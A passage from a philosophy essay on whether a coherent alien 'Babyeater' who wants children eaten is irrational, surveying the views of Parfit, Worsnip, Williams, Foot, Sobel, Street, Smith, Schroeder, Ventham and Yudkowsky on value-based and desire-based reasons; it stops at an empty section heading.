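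Parfit's other argument is more general. The egoist asks why he should give anything up for the sake of other people. Chappell explains that each choice belongs to a particular time as well as a particular person, so someone could also ask why he should give anything up now for the sake of himself in forty years. If the egoist answers that agony feels no better for coming later, Parfit can repeat that it feels no better for being someone else's either. Parfit concludes that egoism is unstable. The egoist could become consistent by no longer requiring people to care about their own futures, but the argument from agony persuaded him that they should.

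The egoist's position is difficult, but he can still reply that it matters a great deal that the later agony will be his own. People dread their own pain differently from a stranger's, and he may think this reflects a real difference in their reasons. Parfit argues elsewhere that personal identity is not what matters in survival, which would weaken this reply. But an egoist who rejects those arguments can hold, without contradicting himself, that he has reason to avoid his own pain but not to prevent other people's.

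Parfit makes a weaker claim about other people's suffering than about our own. He thinks that on every value-based theory, we have reason to want to avoid pain and to prefer the less painful of two ordeals. The theories differ on how much other people count. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, hold that we have most reason to want whatever would be best from an impartial point of view. Most other value-based theories do not require us to be impartial. On these theories, what is most worth achieving may be the well-being of ourselves and the people we love, so a stranger's suffering may give us a much weaker reason than our own would. Parfit still thinks a stranger's suffering gives us some reason to want it to end, and he objects that on desire-based views, the nature of someone's suffering cannot be such a reason.

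Parfit is firmer about extreme cases. He says that if an act would benefit us slightly but kill an innocent person, the death gives us a decisive reason not to do it, and that this reason does not depend on first establishing that the act would be wrong. His claim is about acts rather than desires, but it would be strange if the victim's death counted decisively against killing her and not at all against wanting her killed for its own sake.

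Premise 2 requires much less than impartiality. Disputes about partiality usually concern cases where one person's interests conflict with another's, as when a man must choose between his own life and the lives of several strangers. The coherent Babyeater has no such conflict, because he gets no pleasure, relief or respect from the eating. Even if a baby's agony counted a thousand times less for him than his own, it would still be a reason against his desire, and if premise 3 is true, nothing would outweigh it. The children are also often his own, and theories that let people favour those close to them usually give parents more reason to care about their children.

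But if the reason were that weak, the criticism would be too. Parfit calls a desire contrary to reason when the reasons against having it outweigh any reasons for it, but he reserves "irrational" for desires that are clearly and strongly contrary to reason. To call the Babyeater irrational in this sense, we have to think that the babies' suffering matters a lot.

An egoist who thinks that it counts for nothing can still reject the argument, but he cannot defend the Babyeater's goal. By the egoist's standard, the Babyeater has no reason to pursue the goal because it does him no good, and he has a reason to give it up if it takes up time he could spend on astronomy.

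### A reward for wanting it

Suppose a demon offers to cure every disease in the world if, at midnight tonight, you want babies to be eaten for its own sake. He can read your mind, so pretending won't work. No babies will be eaten as a result. This looks like an excellent reason to want babies to be eaten, so it looks like a counterexample to premise 3.

Parfit would say that it is a reason of the wrong kind to support the desire. He calls a reason to want something "object-given" if it comes from facts about the thing wanted, and "state-given" if it comes from facts about having the desire. Either can concern something's own nature or its effects. If a friend is suffering, for example, we may want it to stop because suffering is bad, or because she could then enjoy life again. These are both object-given reasons. Perhaps sympathy is also good in itself, and perhaps she would be comforted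 to know that we felt it. These are state-given reasons. The same distinctions apply to the Babyeater's desire:

| | In itself | Through its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Babies being eaten | The babies are terrified and die | In a famine, it might save the rest of the tribe |
| Wanting babies eaten | It is a cruel thing to want | A demon rewards people who want it |

The demon's offer belongs in the bottom right of the table. Parfit discusses a similar example, in which he knows he will be tortured tomorrow. He would be happier tonight if he wanted to be tortured, because he would then look forward to it. It might be rational for him to give himself this desire, if he could, but the desire would still be irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". Similarly, you may have every reason to take a pill that would make you want babies eaten before midnight. But the demon's offer does not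 show anything good about babies being eaten, because the cure does not depend on any baby being eaten. If the demon demanded that babies be eaten, you might have a reason to want it, but only as a means.

A reason to make yourself have a desire differs from a reason for the desire in more than name, because the two work differently on people. If someone offered you a million pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you could not believe it just by thinking about the money, though you might go to a hypnotist. The demon's offer leaves you in the same position. By contrast, hearing a child scream can make you want the screaming to stop without any pill or hypnotist, because you learn something from the scream about what is happening to her.

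The distinction also applies to the Babyeaters' history. The benefits their desire brought to their tribes may be reasons to be glad of having it, but they don't show that there is anything good about children being eaten.

The same goes for the fact that the desire would survive reflection. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which involves vividly and repeatedly thinking about the relevant facts. Parfit imagines someone whose horror of gaining weight makes her want to starve to death. Having this desire would not show that she was irrational if a hypnotist had given it to her, but it would if she had reached it by calmly reflecting on the facts. Parfit says that on Brandt's view, being incurably insane may be enough to make our desires rational. Brandt could reply that Parfit has already decided which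 desires are insane. But Brandt's test measures only how firmly someone holds a desire, not whether anything counts in favour of its object.

### Badness and wanting

Parfit contrasts two explanations of why an outcome's badness bears on whether to want it. In the first, which he traces to G. E. Moore, an ordeal's painfulness makes it bad, and its badness gives us a reason to avoid it. In the second, which Scanlon calls the buck-passing view, to say that an ordeal is bad is just to say that it has other features, such as being painful, that give us reasons to avoid it, so its badness is not a further reason. Parfit leans towards the second view. He gives the example of a drug that is good because it is safe and effective, and whose goodness is not a third advantage.

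On the buck-passing view, agreeing that an outcome is bad already means agreeing that we have reason not to want it. But this won't persuade someone who holds a desire-based view, because he can reply that he never agreed the outcome was bad in that sense. This is why the claim that being eaten is terrible for the babies (premise 1) is separate from the claim that other people have reason to care (premise 2).

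### The attraction of the goal

The Babyeater may say that the eating itself strikes him as good. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Chang discusses Scanlon's example of a man whose attention keeps returning to the features of a new computer, as if they were reasons to buy it, although he knows that his old one works perfectly well and that he doesn't need the new features. Something can therefore keep striking a person as worth having when it is not. Unlike this man, the Babyeater trusts his impression, but that does not make it accurate.

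Chang's own view suggests another challenge. She thinks some reasons for action come from the value of what we want, and others from the fact that we want it, in the sense of feeling like it. She sometimes feels like turning a cartwheel as she walks along the pavement, without believing there is any reason to. She argues that feeling like it can itself be a reason. Chang does not discuss baby-eating, but if she is right, a Babyeater who feels like eating a baby may have some reason to do it.

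This would be an uncomfortable result, but it does not refute premise 3, which is about reasons to want something, not reasons to do it. Feeling like turning a cartwheel might justify turning one, but it could hardly justify the feeling itself. Parfit likewise says of desires in general that having one cannot be a reason to have it.

### The comparison with ignoring evidence

Even if the Babyeater has reasons only against his desire, someone might say he is not failing to respond to them, because desires are not responses to reasons. Defenders of premise 4 reply that failing to see what the evidence supports does not excuse a belief, as the overconfident election-watcher shows. Worsnip gives the more extreme example of a man who thinks the earth is flat. The man knows scientists all say otherwise, but he believes they are part of a conspiracy, so their testimony may only make him more confident.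 His beliefs fit together, but we still call him irrational. If his blindness to the evidence does not excuse him, it is not obvious why a similar blindness to the children's screams should excuse the Babyeater.

On Errol Lord's account, a reason bears on whether someone is rational only if that person is at least somewhat disposed to respond to it. A person who is not moved at all by moral reasons may be dangerous, and we may lock him up, but he is not irrational for ignoring them. Worsnip objects that the flat-earther is not disposed to respond to the scientists either, so Lord would have to say that he isn't irrational. Worsnip also finds it odd to criticise people who are half inclined to do what their reasons support while excusing those who are not inclined to do it at all, since the second group seems, if anything, worse off. I think both objections are right, at least if we want to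 keep calling flat-earthers irrational.

Extreme subjective Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and think a person can start with any consistent probabilities, provided she updates them properly on new evidence. Worsnip points out that, on this view, someone could start out almost certain that pink elephants will invade China if it rains tomorrow, and when it rains, she would be fully rational to expect the elephants. Most people will find this incredible, so an opponent of premise 4 would do better to argue that belief and desire are different.

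Evidence matters to a belief because it bears on whether the belief is true, and the flat-earther is trying to be right about the shape of the earth. We can therefore explain what he has missed without saying anything about what is worth caring about. But desires are not true or false. If the children's screams count against the Babyeater's desire, they must bear on whether the outcome is worth wanting, and his defenders doubt that there is any fact about that.

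Parfit points out another difference between beliefs and desires. Beliefs conflict when they can't all be true, but it need not be irrational to have desires that we can't all fulfil, as in the case of the two drowning strangers. Parfit concludes that we can justify some beliefs by showing how they fit with others, but can't justify desires in this way. This doesn't help the Babyeater, since he can't defend his goal by saying how well it fits with his other desires. But it does show that we can't assume that whatever is true of beliefs is also true of desires.

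Worsnip notes that we tend to judge immoral people's rationality by whether their attitudes are consistent, but flat-earthers' rationality by their evidence. He leaves open why. A follower of Hume could explain the difference by saying that there can be evidence for a belief but not for a desire. Another possibility is that we already have plenty of words for bad desires, such as "cruel" and "spiteful", so we need "irrational" less.

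The comparison shows that being consistent does not always prevent irrationality, so the Babyeater's defenders need to explain why desires should be exempt. But it does not show that desires respond to reasons. Agony is better evidence that they do, because wanting to avoid agony seems to be a sensible response to what it is like.

### Worsnip's moderate view

Worsnip accepts a conclusion very close to that of the numbered argument. He holds that gross immorality is substantively but not structurally irrational. By "gross" he means that the moral reasons against an act are strong enough to outweigh any reasons in its favour. His claim is about acts and intentions, but the Babyeater's desire seems similar, since the reasons against it are strong and nothing outweighs them.

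Worsnip uses this view to answer an argument of Philippa Foot's. In 1972, Foot wrote that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency. She added that he need not be irrational, since irrational people are those who in some way defeat their own purposes. She concluded that morality does not necessarily give people reasons, any more than etiquette does. Worsnip replies that this argument uses "irrational" in two senses. If a villain does not defeat his own purposes, he is coherent. To show that he has no reason to be moral, Foot would need to show that he is not ignoring any reasons, which she does not argue.

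Worsnip admits that this does not prove that there are reasons to be moral. He thinks we should assume there are, unless someone can explain how facts about suffering could create moral requirements without also creating reasons. This argument has some force against people like Foot, who accept that moral requirements apply to people who don't care about them, but none against someone who thinks there are no moral requirements.

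### Growing up among Babyeaters

Worsnip makes an exception for people whose ignorance is not their fault, such as Lois with her contaminated fish. He thinks the same plausibly goes for someone who knows all the ordinary facts but has misleading evidence about what matters morally, though some philosophers doubt that this is possible. He says the ignorance must come from misleading evidence or something similar, not from bad reasoning or mere insensitivity. If all moral ignorance were an excuse, his view would amount to saying that people are irrational only when they fail to live up to their own standards.

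Worsnip's example of someone without an excuse is Ben, who wants very much to avoid doing anything wrong. Ben knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, but he eats it because he thinks that this suffering carries little moral weight. Worsnip asks us to suppose that Ben is mistaken and that no unusually misleading evidence led him to his view. On these assumptions, Ben is perfectly coherent but substantively irrational.

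A Babyeater who grew up among Babyeaters seems to have a better excuse than Ben. Every adult he trusts has told him that eating children is good. His language makes it hard to say anything else, and he has seen his tribe punish parents who showed mercy. Most people have accepted moral views from their elders on much less evidence. But the children can talk too, and they have told him they object. He was once a child himself, and presumably did not want to be eaten. He has plenty of evidence against the practice, but has learned to discount it.

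Whether Worsnip's exception covers a Babyeater may depend on why he discounts the children's pleas. Suppose the aliens adopt a human orphan. She feels the force of the pleas, but her teachers tell her that this feeling is a weakness good people overcome. Her mistake comes from misleading testimony, so she has a reasonable excuse, at least until she meets people who are horrified by what she believes. A native Babyeater might instead have a mind that the pleas don't affect at all. This is closer to insensitivity, which Worsnip does not accept as an excuse.

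We can call someone irrational without blaming him. A person born unable to follow a simple argument reasons badly, though he is not at fault. We could likewise say that the native Babyeater, who didn't choose his mind, responds badly to his reasons through no fault of his own. Treating him more harshly than the orphan may then be less unfair than it seems. Worsnip's word "culpable" makes it harder to see that someone can be irrational without being at fault, because it suggests that only blameworthy ignorance can leave someone irrational.

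Parfit would allow the Babyeaters fewer excuses. In his account, whether a desire is rational depends on the person's non-normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what is the case rather than about what is good or what there is reason to do. Someone could therefore have an excuse if his elders taught him that the young feel nothing, but not if they taught him that the pain of the young is worth wanting. The coherent Babyeater has true beliefs about the children's pain, so nothing he learned about goodness would make his desire rational.

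If Worsnip is right and Parfit is too strict, some Babyeaters are not irrational for wanting babies eaten. They would still have a reason not to want it, just as Lois has a reason not to eat the fish.

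## Answering the view that all reasons come from desires

On the desire-based view, the children's terror gives the coherent Babyeater a reason to stop only if it connects with something he cares about. How plausible this is depends on which desires count.

On the crudest version of this view, people have reason to do whatever would satisfy their present desires. Bernard Williams called this the "sub-Humean model" in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) and thought it too simple. Someone who wants a gin and tonic, and doesn't know that his glass contains petrol, has no reason to drink it. Williams also counted loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things among a person's motives, along with cravings.

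Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, describes an improved version of this view, though he does not defend it. On this version, a person has a reason to do something only if it would satisfy a desire they would have after deliberating rationally from their current desires. To deliberate rationally, they must take account of all the relevant facts, vividly appreciate what each option would be like, and follow modest rules such as wanting the most efficient means to their ends.

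This leaves plenty of room for criticism. A man who shoots deer for fun, and has never thought about the ones he wounds, may have reason to stop today if thinking about them properly would put him off. The aliens in Yudkowsky's story love their young, so each parent probably has some reason to spare them.

It is harder to show that the coherent Babyeater has a reason to stop, because he already knows the facts. We can also suppose that he has imagined being eaten as vividly as anyone could, and felt nothing. He might still have a reason to stop if the practice took up too many clear nights, or if a human warship would destroy his city in reprisal. But if stopping would serve nothing he cares about, then on this view he has no reason to stop, and he has a reason to carry on, because eating babies gets him what he wants.

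### Foot and the rules of etiquette

Philippa Foot defended a similar conclusion about morality in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Kant had called moral requirements categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of what those people want. Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette do too. A guest invited in the third person should reply in the third person, and he breaks the rule if he writes "I'd love to come", even if he doesn't care about it. But few people think the rule by itself gives a guest who doesn't care about it a reason to follow it. So anyone who thinks morality is categorical in a way etiquette is not must mean that moral considerations give everyone reasons. Foot denied that they do, because she thought a villain is not irrational unless he defeats his own purposes. Worsnip, as we have seen, replies that this argument uses "irrational"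 in two senses and shows only that the villain is coherent. Foot's definition of irrationality as defeating one's own purposes is narrow even as an account of incoherence, since it leaves out people with contradictory beliefs.

Anyone who rejects Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette still has to say how the two differ. Suffering is the obvious difference, since the guest's informal reply hurts nobody. Foot could answer that suffering explains why most of us care more about morality than about etiquette, but that someone who cares about neither has no more reason to be moral than the guest has to reply formally.

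### Williams on the cruel man

Williams calls a reason internal if it depends on a person's motives in the way just described, and external if the person would have it whatever his motives were. He later gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. *Morality without Categoricity* (Ventham 2023) quotes Williams's list of things we can say about such a man, including "ungrateful", "selfish" and "brutal". Someone who believes in external reasons wants to add that the man has a reason to be nicer. Williams thinks this amounts to accusing the man of irrationality, and he calls the accusation bluff. The accusation seems to identify a mistake in the man's thinking, but the accuser has already given up the claim that the man is overlooking something he cares about.

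Worsnip finds the same ambiguity here as in Foot's argument. It would be bluff to call the man incoherent. But the dispute is about whether he is failing to respond to a reason, and Williams's remark does not settle that.

Williams has a second argument, which is more complicated. Worsnip reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for that reason to explain his doing it.
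2. An external reason cannot explain an action by itself, because a person can have one whatever his motives are. It could explain an action only if he came to believe that he had the reason, and the belief moved him.
3. In coming to believe this, he would have to be getting something right. So if he has an external reason, he would come to be moved by it if he deliberated rationally, whatever he wanted at first.
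4. But rational deliberation can produce a new motive only out of motives that a person already has.
5. If deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to act, his reason is internal. If it would not, he has no reason.

Suppose the coherent Babyeater gives up eating children after a human officer makes a speech to him. If the speech showed him that the practice conflicted with something he already cared about, he had an internal reason to stop all along. Otherwise, according to Williams, the speech changed him much as a drug might, without his reasoning his way to the change.

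Worsnip again asks what "rational" means. If rational deliberation only makes a person's attitudes more coherent, believers in external reasons should reject step 3, because they never claimed that coherence would lead everyone to be moved by these reasons. If it also includes responding to reasons, they can accept step 3 and reject step 4. On this view, a rational Babyeater would see that the children's terror counts against eating them, and would form a new motive in response. Anyone who insists that this is impossible is just denying that there are external reasons. Williams might say that human minds do not work like this, but Worsnip thinks his opponents can deny that too, and that at best the two sides are in a standoff.

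I think that is the right result, but it also creates a problem for Worsnip's side. Anyone who believes in an external reason can now easily meet Williams's demand. A man who thinks that everyone has reason to avenge every insult can say that people who responded properly to their reasons would want revenge. The demand that reasons be able to move us therefore rules out neither his view nor the claim about the children. Korsgaard made a related point against Williams, which Sobel repeats in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. If reasons must be able to motivate people who deliberate soundly, we need to know what sound deliberation is before we can apply the test, so we can't use the test to find out what sound deliberation is.

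Foot and Williams could still appeal to the widespread feeling that a clear-headed villain is not irrational. The desire-based view explains this feeling on the grounds that he has no reason to be good. Worsnip replies that this can't be the whole explanation, because many people also feel that Ben, a meat-eater who thinks animal suffering carries little moral weight, is not irrational. If eating meat is wrong, Ben has a reason not to do it even on the desire-based view, since he wants to avoid doing wrong. Innocent ignorance can't explain the feeling either, because Ben has no such excuse. A simpler explanation for both cases is that the men's attitudes are coherent.

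### Sobel and Heathwood on future agony

Parfit imagines a man who chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain now. This case is awkward for the desire-based view because the man seems to have a reason to avoid the agony even though he does not care about avoiding it. The objection depends on the claims that disliking a sensation is different from wanting it to stop, and that a desire-based view can appeal only to present desires.

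Sobel disputes both. He thinks that liking one taste more than another is, or at least always comes with, a preference for one experience over the other because of how it feels. Nobody is better informed about what a sensation is like than the person having it, so someone who thinks reasons come from informed desires has most reason to trust these desires. As for the man's future desires, Sobel proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it. The man will have a strong reason to escape the agony when it comes, so he has a reason today to avoid it.

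The Transfer Principle applies to people whether or not they care about their futures, so it may seem to be the sort of requirement that the desire-based view was supposed to exclude. Sobel replies that the view always included some requirements like this. For example, it bases a person's reasons on what he would want if he were better informed, even if he has no interest in being better informed. The Transfer Principle requires people to serve whatever concerns they will have, without requiring them to have any particular concerns. A requirement to help anyone in distress would be different, because some people have no concerns that it would serve.

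Thomas Nagel suggested in 1970 that any good argument that a person must consider his own future concerns may also show that he must consider other people's. Parfit's challenge to the egoist is similar. Sobel replies, much as the egoist did, that a person's future concerns are his own in a way that other people's are not.

If Sobel is right, we can infer much less about the Babyeater from the man who chooses agony than it seemed. On Sobel's view, the man has a reason to avoid the agony despite his present indifference because he will care about it when it comes, whereas the Babyeater will never care about the children's agony. Parfit would then have to return to an older objection, that people have reasons to be moral no matter what they want. Sobel points out that the argument from agony was supposed to improve on that objection, because many defenders of the desire-based view are willing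 to deny that everyone has reasons to be moral.

The Transfer Principle may even make matters worse for the children. A merciful parent might know that an illness will turn her into a coherent Babyeater next year. She will then have a reason to eat her children, so the principle seems to give her a reason now to keep them within reach. Sobel mentions someone who foresees that he will become vicious and want to torture people, but sets aside cases where a person's present and future values conflict and admits that they need more discussion.

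Heathwood thinks Parfit was right to exclude future desires. The main arguments for the desire-based view are supposed to show that reasons must connect with what can move a person now. If Parfit's indifferent smoker has a reason to stop smoking, then a reason can fail to move a rational person, which Williams's argument was meant to rule out.

Sobel accepts this, and thinks that the best desire-based views must differ from Williams's. On these views, my reasons depend on what a fully informed version of me would want me to do. She might want me to read a certain book but have no wish to read it herself, because she already knows what is in it. I may have no wish to read it because I don't know what is in it. So I can have a reason to read the book that moves neither of us. This seems sensible, but it means Sobel can't reject the Babyeater's supposed reason merely because it would never move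 him. He needs some other argument that reasons must come from the agent's own concerns. Heathwood acknowledges that his criticism does not apply to anyone who has such an argument.

### Pleasure and the charge of arbitrariness

Choosing between ice cream flavours poses a problem for the opposite, value-based view. If I am in the mood for chocolate, I have more reason to order it than vanilla, and it is hard to believe that this is because chocolate is the better flavour. My desire seems to give me the reason. A defender of the value-based view can say that the reason comes from the enjoyment I will get, but Heathwood thinks that to enjoy an experience is to have it while wanting to be having it. On his account, the reason still seems to depend on a desire.

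He answers that the reason comes from the whole state of enjoyment, not from the desire that is part of it. Truth is similarly part of knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But if knowledge is worth having, it doesn't follow that I have a reason to make things true. Likewise, enjoyment could be good, and give me a reason to order chocolate, without any desire giving me a reason by itself.

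Heathwood also uses this to explain how the value-based view avoids an objection that Parfit and others raise to the desire-based one. If we ask the Babyeater why he wants babies eaten, and he says that he just does, he has not justified wanting it. Parfit thinks that a desire we have no reason to have cannot give us a reason to do anything, and that desire-based theories are therefore "built on sand". Sobel has a good reply. Parfit himself thinks that we have no reason to like the sensations we like, and yet that our liking them gives us reasons, so he can't object in general to reasons that start from something we have no reason for. Heathwood can say that reasons start from enjoyment, which is good, rather than from an unsupported desire.

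On Heathwood's account, a child's agony depends partly on her own desire that it stop, but her agony could still give the Babyeater, as well as her, a reason to end it. The facts about taste do not settle whether it does, since someone could accept everything Heathwood says about enjoyment and still think that each person has reason to care only about his own enjoyment.

### Shemmer on mistakes about what we care about

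Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, looks for a middle position. He imagines himself as a careless young mountaineer who jumps between rocks without a rope and says he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair. Like Williams, Shemmer thinks reasons ultimately come only from present desires. He finds Sobel's appeal to personal identity unconvincing because different times can call for different attitudes. A person's birthday in ten years will still be their own, but they have no reason to celebrate it today. He also thinks people differ in how much weight they give their future reasons, and that we do not usually find this irrational.

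Shemmer's own proposal relies on the fact that people are often wrong about what they care about. Temptation, anger and social pressure can make something seem less important to us than it is. For example, Ilya, who is 20, is about to take a two-week road trip and expects his friends to urge him to drive too fast. He decides in advance to treat his future safety as very important, and not to let the arguments he hears at the wheel overturn this decision. He may have hours to reconsider, but more time won't help if the pressure is distorting his sense of what matters to him. Shemmer compares the decision to a constitution, which is deliberately harder to change than an ordinary law.

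A similar policy could protect other people. A man who knows that he says unforgivable things to his brother when angry may have reason, during a quarrel, to distrust his feeling that he doesn't care what happens to his brother. Perhaps the same is true of some of Yudkowsky's aliens, who love their children but are under enormous pressure to sacrifice them. But the coherent Babyeater really does want babies to be eaten, so he is not mistaken about what he cares about.

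### Smith's derivation

Michael Smith's answer to Parfit is the only one that would also condemn the Babyeater. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith starts with the idea that a fact is a reason for an attitude if it is evidence that the attitude is correct. Evidence that someone is trustworthy is a reason to trust him, and evidence that an outcome is desirable is a reason to want it. Smith thinks that an outcome is desirable, very roughly, if we would want it when fully informed and rational. On this account, the children's screams count against wanting the children eaten if the screams are evidence that a fully rational Babyeater would not want this.

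Smith's argument about what a fully rational person would want is much like the one in his later lecture on agency. He thinks a fully coherent mind would include a very strong desire not to interfere with anyone's ability to form beliefs for good reasons or to get what they want. Agony is bound to undermine both abilities. So a fully rational person would want to avoid agony, and everyone, including the man who doesn't care, has a reason to want to avoid it.

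Parfit objected that on a desire-based view people can be rational whatever they care about. Smith replies that Parfit confuses the view's starting points with everything that follows from them. The view may end up requiring people to avoid agony, even though it does not start with that requirement.

For the same reason, it may require the Babyeater to leave the children alone. But Smith gives no detailed argument here for the extension to other people, which was also the weakest step in his lecture. If that step fails, he has explained at most why the Babyeater should avoid his own agony.

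His explanation of what is wrong with agony is also strange. He says agony is bad because it stops us thinking and acting, and he suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from ordinary pain. But most of us would want to avoid terrible pain even if it left our minds perfectly clear. If the Babyeater should spare the children only to protect their ability to reason, the account seems to leave out the pain of being eaten.

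### Schroeder and reasons that any desire can explain

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder tries to show that a desire-based view can explain why everyone has moral reasons without assuming that everyone has the same desire. He says that a reason is a fact that helps explain why an action would promote something a person wants. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Ronnie's desire explains why this fact is a reason for him, but the desire is not part of the reason, and he need not think about it when he decides to go.

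Some reasons may not depend on any particular desire. Someone who wants new shoes is more likely to get them if she has true beliefs about the shops, and someone who wants world peace also does better with true beliefs. If every desire works like this, then everyone who wants anything has a reason to avoid false beliefs, and nobody can lose that reason by wanting something else. Schroeder hopes that moral reasons are similar. The Babyeater would then have a reason to spare the children because he wants something, no matter what it is.

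It is hard to show that sparing a child promotes every desire a person might have. A child who grows up might help the Babyeater with his telescope, or have a hundred children of her own for him to eat. These would be reasons to spare her, but weak ones, and the second is not the kind of reason we were looking for. Schroeder can reply that a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give that reason in deliberation, which in turn depends on further reasons. In his view, the weight does not depend on how strong the desire is or how much the action promotes it.

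The same separation of weight from desire let him say that Villanelle has almost no reason to use her cleaver. Here it would allow even a slight connection with the Babyeater's desires to support a weighty reason. But we would still need to show that a connection exists in every case, and that the further reasons support giving the Babyeater's reason a lot of weight. Sobel, who is not persuaded, describes Schroeder as arguing that defenders of the desire-based view have real hope of showing that everyone has strong reasons to be moral.

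### Street and the coherent eccentric

Sharon Street thinks we should not expect to find reasons that don't come from our desires. According to her constructivism, a fact is a reason for someone if his judgement that it is a reason would withstand scrutiny in light of all his other judgements about reasons. He can be wrong about many of his reasons, because his judgements may rest on false beliefs or conflict with values that matter more to him. But he has no standpoint outside all his values from which to judge the whole set mistaken.

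Street applies this to people she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, including Gibbard's Caligula. If torturing people really fits with everything else Caligula values, she accepts that he has most reason to torture them. She would have to say the same of the coherent Babyeater, who has no reason to change.

Street tries to make this easier to accept. As Shemmer reports, she thinks that most of us do have reasons to avoid future agony, because we care about it, and that we wrongly generalise from ourselves to everyone. If we managed to imagine someone coherent who truly did not care about his future agony, we would no longer think he was mistaken. No human being is much like Caligula, and people who behave cruelly usually have other values that give them reason to stop.

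Street's suggestion worked quite well for Indy, who detaches himself from his pain on Tuesdays, because the details showed that his Tuesday pains did not make him suffer. But however much we learn about the Babyeater's history and his idea of honour, the children will be just as frightened. More detail can show us how his values fit together, but that was never in doubt. Street can fairly say that our horror is not evidence that he is making a mistake, but it is hard to see what further detail would make the children's fear seem irrelevant to what he should want.

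### Cruel but not unreasonable

A defender of the desire-based view can still say a great deal against the Babyeater without claiming that he is unreasonable. He is cruel, callous, and dangerous to children. Officers of a passing ship who care about the children have reason to stop him, by force if necessary, and the children have even stronger reasons to escape.

Ventham argues that the desire-based view does not conflict with objective moral standards. She compares morality to the law of a country, which can exist without applying to everyone. In her view, what is morally good does not depend on anybody's desires, but only people with moral desires have moral obligations. Most of us have such desires even when we don't feel them, just as a philosopher who wants to stay in bed still wants to get some work done. We can criticise people who have these desires for failing to do what they ought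 to do. Ventham concedes that someone with no moral desires is not failing to do what they ought, except in the sense in which a rude guest ought to follow etiquette, but we can still call that person selfish or mean.

Benjamin Kiesewetter thinks this is not enough. In his view, criticising someone means saying that she had decisive reason to act differently, so we cannot coherently criticise her while admitting that she had sufficient reason for what she did. Ventham replies that we criticise many things that have no reason to be different, such as boring paintings and noisy birds, and that our criticism of people is often more like this than philosophers suppose.

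Ventham is right that criticism need not always imply a reason. But we don't resent a noisy bird or expect it to apologise, and many people want to say something stronger about a torturer than that he falls short of a standard. Ventham also compares people without moral desires to very young children, who are not yet subject to moral requirements, but this comparison fits the Babyeater badly. We excuse a toddler who pulls a cat's tail largely because he doesn't understand what he is doing, and the Babyeater understands exactly that.

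Calling the Babyeater unreasonable would probably not persuade him to stop, and to that extent Williams was right that the charge gives us no extra power over him. But calling a flat-earther irrational rarely persuades him either, and the charge may still be true. More importantly, the value-based and desire-based views differ on what we could say if the Babyeater changed. Suppose he wakes up one morning horrified by what he has done. On the value-based view, he may have come to appreciate a reason he had all along. On the desire-based view, if nothing in his earlier values supported this change, he has different reasons because he now wants something different, but he has not corrected a mistake.

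The desire-based view also implies that some bystanders have no reason to help. Heathwood gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. On the value-based view, a passer-by has a reason to pull her out even if he doesn't care about her and could never be made to care. On the desire-based view, he has no reason to save her if doing so would serve nothing else he wants. An officer on the human ship who felt nothing for the aliens' children would likewise have no reason to rescue them. Someone who readily calls the Babyeater cruel but not unreasonable may be more reluctant to say that this officer has no reason to help.

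## Whether the two sides disagree or talk past each other

The Babyeater and his critics may be talking past each other, like an Englishman who says that football is played with a round ball and an American who says that it is played with an oval one. Both can be telling the truth, because they use "football" for different games. Likewise, the Babyeater says that it is right to eat children and his critics say that it is wrong and unreasonable, but if each side's words stand for its own values, neither contradicts the other. Calling his goal contrary to reason would then mean only that he doesn't share human standards, which he already knows.

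### Prime numbers and the meaning of "right"

Yudkowsky, who invented the Babyeaters, thinks something like this is true of them, although he denies that it makes morality relative. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that "right" stands for a very long list of questions about a situation, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The list also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so nobody can write it out in full. But the list is fixed, and it doesn't include what the speaker wants. He says that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still not be right. He might do it, but something other than morality would be controlling him.

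In *No License To Be Human*, Yudkowsky discusses the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who devote their lives to building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, although the Pebblesorters have no general idea of a prime. One of them might show that a heap of 91 is incorrect by laying a row of 13 pebbles at right angles to a row of 7. A human who kicks over a heap of three is not disputing that three is prime. Likewise, Yudkowsky thinks the Pebblesorters have no view about what is right, because they are talking about prime numbers.

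Yudkowsky said the same of the alien Babyeaters in a 2010 discussion, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. He argued that a computer that translates the aliens' word as "morality" has made an error. With a better translation, the aliens would accept what we say about morality, and we would accept what they say about "babyeating". Both sides could also see that humans care about morality and Babyeaters care about babyeating. Some participants called this relativism, because our standard is singled out only by the fact that humans happen to care about it. Yudkowsky replied that this fact explains why people save babies but does not make saving them right. The justification, in his view, is that babies should live and be happy. He refuses to call our standard "h-right", short for "human-right", because the name would suggest that being human justifies something.

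On this theory, it can be true that the Babyeater's goal is unjustified. Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012) describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. He says it is an objective, logical fact that there is no justification for maximising paperclips. But the machine is not trying to do what is justified. Similarly, a Babyeater could agree that his goal is "unreasonable" in the human sense and keep pursuing it, much as a chess player can agree that his moves would be illegal in draughts.

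### Chappell's reconstruction and his objections

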